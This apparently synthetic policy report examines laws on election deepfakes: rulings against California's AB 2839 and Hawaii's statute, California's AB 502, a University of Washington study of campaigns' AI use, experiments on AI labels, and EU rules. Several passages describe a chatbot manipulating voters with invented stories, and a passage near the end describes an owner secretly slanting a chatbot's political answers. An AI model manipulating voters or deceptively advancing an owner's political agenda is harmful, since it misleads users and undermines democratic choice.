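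California's AB 2839, passed in September 2024, was one of the broadest state laws. It covered deceptive AI content that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, starting 120 days before an election. Satire was legal only with a label, and anyone who received the content could sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law together with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist.

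Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that deepfakes endanger elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But because California's deepfake law restricted political speech according to its content, the state also had to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Mendez ruled that it had not, since it could have relied on fact-checking, public education and existing defamation laws, or limited the right to sue to candidates who had actually suffered harm.

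Mendez also objected that the law punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, so an invented endorsement from a war hero would have been legal. Speakers could not easily tell what the law covered. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else, and the state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was illegal. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". The label had to be as large as the largest other text, which in many videos would have filled the screen.

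The ruling is legally narrower than its language suggests, because it protects only the people who sued from enforcement of the law. California appealed, and in March 2026 two groups urged the appeals court to uphold the decision (*FIRE and TechFreedom's Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026)*). Mendez had also struck down a companion law that made platforms remove election deepfakes when users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

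Federal judge Shanlyn Park reached a similar result in January 2026, striking down a Hawaii law against distributing deceptive AI content. The law applied to anyone who recklessly disregarded the *risk* of harming a candidate or changing how people vote, unless the content carried a prominent disclaimer. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) show that Park gave much weight to alternatives to the ban. The state's expert agreed that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not give up free speech to save money.

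Both judges were probably too optimistic about the alternatives. In California, the challengers' expert named Grok as a fact-checking tool that already works on a large scale, but most of the popular chatbots that Ahmed and his colleagues tested in 2026 could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video. Defamation suits usually take far longer than an election campaign, and media literacy is little help against a fake that viewers cannot tell from a real recording. But the states had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and they offered little evidence.

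Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in force, though no court has approved it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the law because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask. In a separate challenge by Elon Musk's company X, a judge ruled in December 2025 that X lacked standing to bring one of its claims (FindLaw). Minnesota's attorney general has since asked the court to dismiss X's revised case, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

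California rewrote its own law in September 2026. The new version, AB 502, answers many of Mendez's objections, as the bill's text on CalMatters shows:

| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes of candidates | Those likely to harm a candidate | Those that would matter to voters' decisions |
| Period before an election | 120 days | 30 days |
| Satire | Legal only with a label | Also legal without one if a reasonable person would recognise it |
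| Recipients of the content | Could sue | Can no longer sue |
| Label on a candidate's video of himself or herself | As large as the largest other text | At least 4% of the height or width of the screen, whichever is less |

AB 502 also covers a fake that helps a candidate, so it no longer favours one side in the way Mendez criticised. A judge would still have to decide what matters to voters, and the law still treats candidates' fakes of themselves more leniently than other people's fakes of them. It took effect about six weeks before the midterms, too late to show much about how it works in practice.

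### Free speech and the risk of abuse

The free-speech objection applies even to well-written statutes. Clay Calvert, in AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, draws on a Supreme Court case about a crude magazine parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. Falwell lost, and the Court pointed to a long American tradition of savage political cartoons, including one that showed George Washington as an ass. A realistic AI video can belong to this tradition, as the advertisement about Sherrod Brown and the leftover cake does. Parody has to resemble its target, so a law against convincing imitations will also restrict some parody.

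Defenders of these laws can reply that a forged recording is more like forged evidence than like a cartoon. The law already punishes some lies, such as fraud, and a voter who acts on a forged confession has not taken part in a free debate. This is a good argument for banning some fakes, but not every fake that might damage a candidate.

Mendez suggested that a law limited to false claims about when, where or how to vote would be easier to defend. It would cover an AI voice that gives the wrong polling date. Hawaii already bans knowingly false reports that a candidate has withdrawn, which was the lie in the Buenos Aires video. But laws this narrow would not cover the invented conversation between Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani.

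Governments can also use such laws against their opponents. One woman who challenged Hawaii's law wanted to post an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Green had appointed the state attorney general, one of the officials who could enforce the law. Hawaii had not prosecuted the woman, but Park warned that such a vague standard could lead officials to punish views they dislike.

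Laws against online falsehoods can be used against a government's political opponents. Singapore's 2019 law lets ministers order people to post corrections, and the first order went to a member of an opposition party.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by having independent courts decide cases, allowing only the person depicted to sue, and defining the forbidden lie precisely. AB 502 partly follows this approach. These safeguards work only where courts are independent, though a government without independent courts has other ways to silence critics. Having no law is also risky, because a governing party can make deepfakes of its opponents, as the well-funded Fidesz might have done to Péter Magyar.

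### Do campaigns use less AI where the law restricts it?

The largest study of campaigns' compliance is *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, by Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber at the University of Washington. They listed 12,977 candidates in federal, state and local elections from 2023 to 2025 and collected text and images from the candidates' websites, X accounts and emails. They found no usable content for about 45% of the candidates, so the comparisons between states cover only about 7,200.

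The researchers ran the text through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a passage AI wrote. They asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to identify AI-generated images. Pangram flagged 7.6% of almost 30,000 text samples, and GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of about 104,600 images. The researchers combined the results to give each candidate a score from 0 (no AI) to 1 (all AI).

The 6.1% figure for AI images is weak evidence. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 pictures that an earlier study had classified, half of them as AI-made. The model wrongly flagged 5.2% of the whole set as AI, or about one in ten of the real pictures. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1% of a collection that had no AI images at all. It also missed about a third of the AI pictures. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the earlier study, but the test does not support treating the results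 as a minimum. Text detection is probably more reliable, except for short posts on X.

Average AI-use scores in state legislative races rose between 2024 and 2025, from 0.057 to 0.076 for lower houses and from 0.055 to 0.089 for upper houses. The score for US House races more than doubled, but the 2025 figure comes from only six special elections. Incumbents scored 0.014 lower than challengers, or about 20%. Incumbents' greater funding does not explain this gap, since better-funded campaigns used slightly more AI.

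Hardly any candidates disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found a disclosure on one website and in none of 505 randomly chosen X posts whose images the model had flagged. This does not show that candidates broke the law, because most state laws cover only deceptive content and do not require a label when a candidate uses a chatbot to polish a paragraph about schools. Some of the flagged images may also be real photographs. The Wesleyan Media Project found that 73% of AI advertisements in the midterms had no disclaimer, which is better evidence of secrecy, although many states did not require one.

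To study the effect of state laws, the researchers compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect, using candidates elsewhere to account for changes over time. A negative number means less AI content under a law:

| Candidates | Difference in AI score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
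| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The study's abstract reports no measurable reduction, which is correct for all candidates together, while its introduction correctly reports "modestly less" AI content in federal races. The researchers caution that neither result shows that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

There are good reasons to doubt the federal result. Almost all the congressional candidates ran in 2024, and only 18 in the special elections of 2023 and 2025, so very few could be compared before and after a law. The drop of 0.035 is also suspiciously large. The average score in US House races in 2024 was 0.062, so it would mean that laws aimed at deceptive content eliminated more than half of all AI content. In a second analysis, which relied more on comparing states with each other, candidates under disclosure laws used about 6% more AI and those under bans about 15% more,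 perhaps because states where campaigns use a lot of AI are more likely to regulate it.

The study also counted California's AB 2839 as a law in force, although Mendez had suspended it in October 2024. The comparison could not show whether the laws reduce deception, even with perfect data, because it measured all AI text and images, whether deceptive or not, and left out video. A law could stop every deceptive deepfake in a state without visibly changing these scores. Researchers could test the laws better by asking people to judge whether each advertisement misrepresents someone, without telling them which state it comes from, and then comparing the number of misleading advertisements before and after each law.

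### What labels do to viewers

Even when campaigns use labels, the labels may have little effect. Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont lawmakers that research is unclear on whether labels work, and that their effects are small and depend on the wording. Experiments since ChatGPT's release suggest that a label can make people doubt a claim without making an argument less persuasive.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and even if a human had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect. Labelling content as AI-generated is therefore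 a poor substitute for labelling it false, and it also makes people trust accurate content somewhat less.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about policies. Some were told that AI had written the message, others that a human had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference, although most people believed the labels. This makes sense, because an argument for importing cheaper medicines is no weaker if a machine wrote it. The result also fits the experiments on presidential candidates, in which participants knew they were talking to an AI.

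*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) found that warning viewers about a deepfake only partly prevented it from influencing them. Participants watched a deepfake of a person admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing. A fake confession is worthless as evidence, but many participants were still influenced by it when they judged the person's guilt, even if they had been warned that the video was fake and believed the warning. The people in the videos were strangers to them, so voters who already have a firm opinion of a candidate may react differently.

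Labels can also hurt honest campaigns. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites an experiment by Dempsey (2026) in which voters found a candidate less authentic and trustworthy after seeing a disclosure that campaign material used AI. A campaign may therefore lose trust by labelling a harmless AI image of a sunrise, while one that hides the fact that a confession is fake loses nothing unless somebody catches it. Voters who learn to expect labels on AI content may also mistake an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

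Lawmakers could limit these problems by requiring labels only where a fake could mislead people about something important, and by requiring those labels to identify what is false. Viewers would learn more from "James Talarico did not say this" than from "AI GENERATED". But campaigns would resist such a label, and American courts might well treat it as compelled speech.

### What European law covers

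The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

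Suppose a party's chatbot uses invented stories to frighten pensioners into switching their votes. A regulator could run a randomised experiment to show that the chatbot changes decisions, but it would then have to argue that voting for a different party is a significant harm, which no regulator could do without seeming to take sides. The ban might work better against a chatbot that tricks people into not voting, since losing a vote harms people whichever party they support.

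The Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-made output so that software can detect it. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add these marks. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For satire, the disclosure must not spoil the work, which makes the rule gentler than California's first law. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A party could therefore avoid labelling its AI-written articles by having an employee check them and taking responsibility for them. A foreign influence operation is likely to ignore the duty, as participants in Kieslich and colleagues' study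 expected.

The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence elections or votes as *high-risk*. This category would include a chatbot built to canvass voters, but not software that only helps a campaign plan its schedule, because voters never see its output. Makers of high-risk systems will have to assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

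Since 10 October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has required political advertisements in the EU to identify their sponsor and the election they concern. Campaigns may target people online only with data that those people have provided and explicitly agreed to let them use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin. These rules protect privacy and make sponsors easier to trace, but they probably reduce persuasion only slightly, because personalisation adds little to a chatbot's effect.

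The regulation also led Meta and Google to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, which seems to have pushed Fidesz towards AI videos. Rules for paid advertising may therefore move some campaigning to places where voters cannot as easily see who is behind a message.

### Why no law yet deals with a slanted chatbot

Media-concentration law is the natural remedy for an opinion monopoly. Under the European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since 8 August 2025, EU countries must assess how media mergers would affect the range of views and editorial independence. The assessment expressly includes effects on the formation of public opinion, and it covers mergers involving online platforms that provide access to media content.

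But the test applies only when companies merge. National regulators would have to examine the deal if OpenAI bought a newspaper publisher, but they would have no merger to examine if ChatGPT became most citizens' main source of news because people liked it. Germany's 30% rule also covers companies that grow without mergers, but it is based on television viewing. Regulators could extend it to chatbots by counting how many people rely on each one for political information, though they would need usage data that only the companies have.

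Other European rules are more relevant to the problem. Since August 2025, the makers of the most powerful AI models have had to assess and reduce serious risks to society. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice as a way to comply. The code lists harmful manipulation among these risks, and xAI has signed the chapter that contains it. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms and search engines to examine risks to elections. Both approaches rely heavily on companies to assess themselves, and an owner who slants a chatbot on purpose has little reason to report it. The rule on high-risk systems probably would not help either, because it depends on a system's intended use, and the owner would describe the chatbot as a general assistant.

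American law limits the misuse even less. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers chatbot answers, but a law requiring chatbots to be politically neutral would face a serious challenge.

Such a law would also let officials define neutrality, so a rule meant to limit an owner's power over public opinion can increase the government's. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Supporters see the order as a safeguard against biased AI, but it also gives companies that want government contracts a reason to consider how the administration will judge their chatbots' political answers.

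A more modest law could require large providers to publish their hidden instructions, announce changes that affect political answers, and keep older versions available to independent researchers. Researchers could then compare versions, as journalists did with Grok, and show the public many of the changes without an official having to decide which answers are correct.
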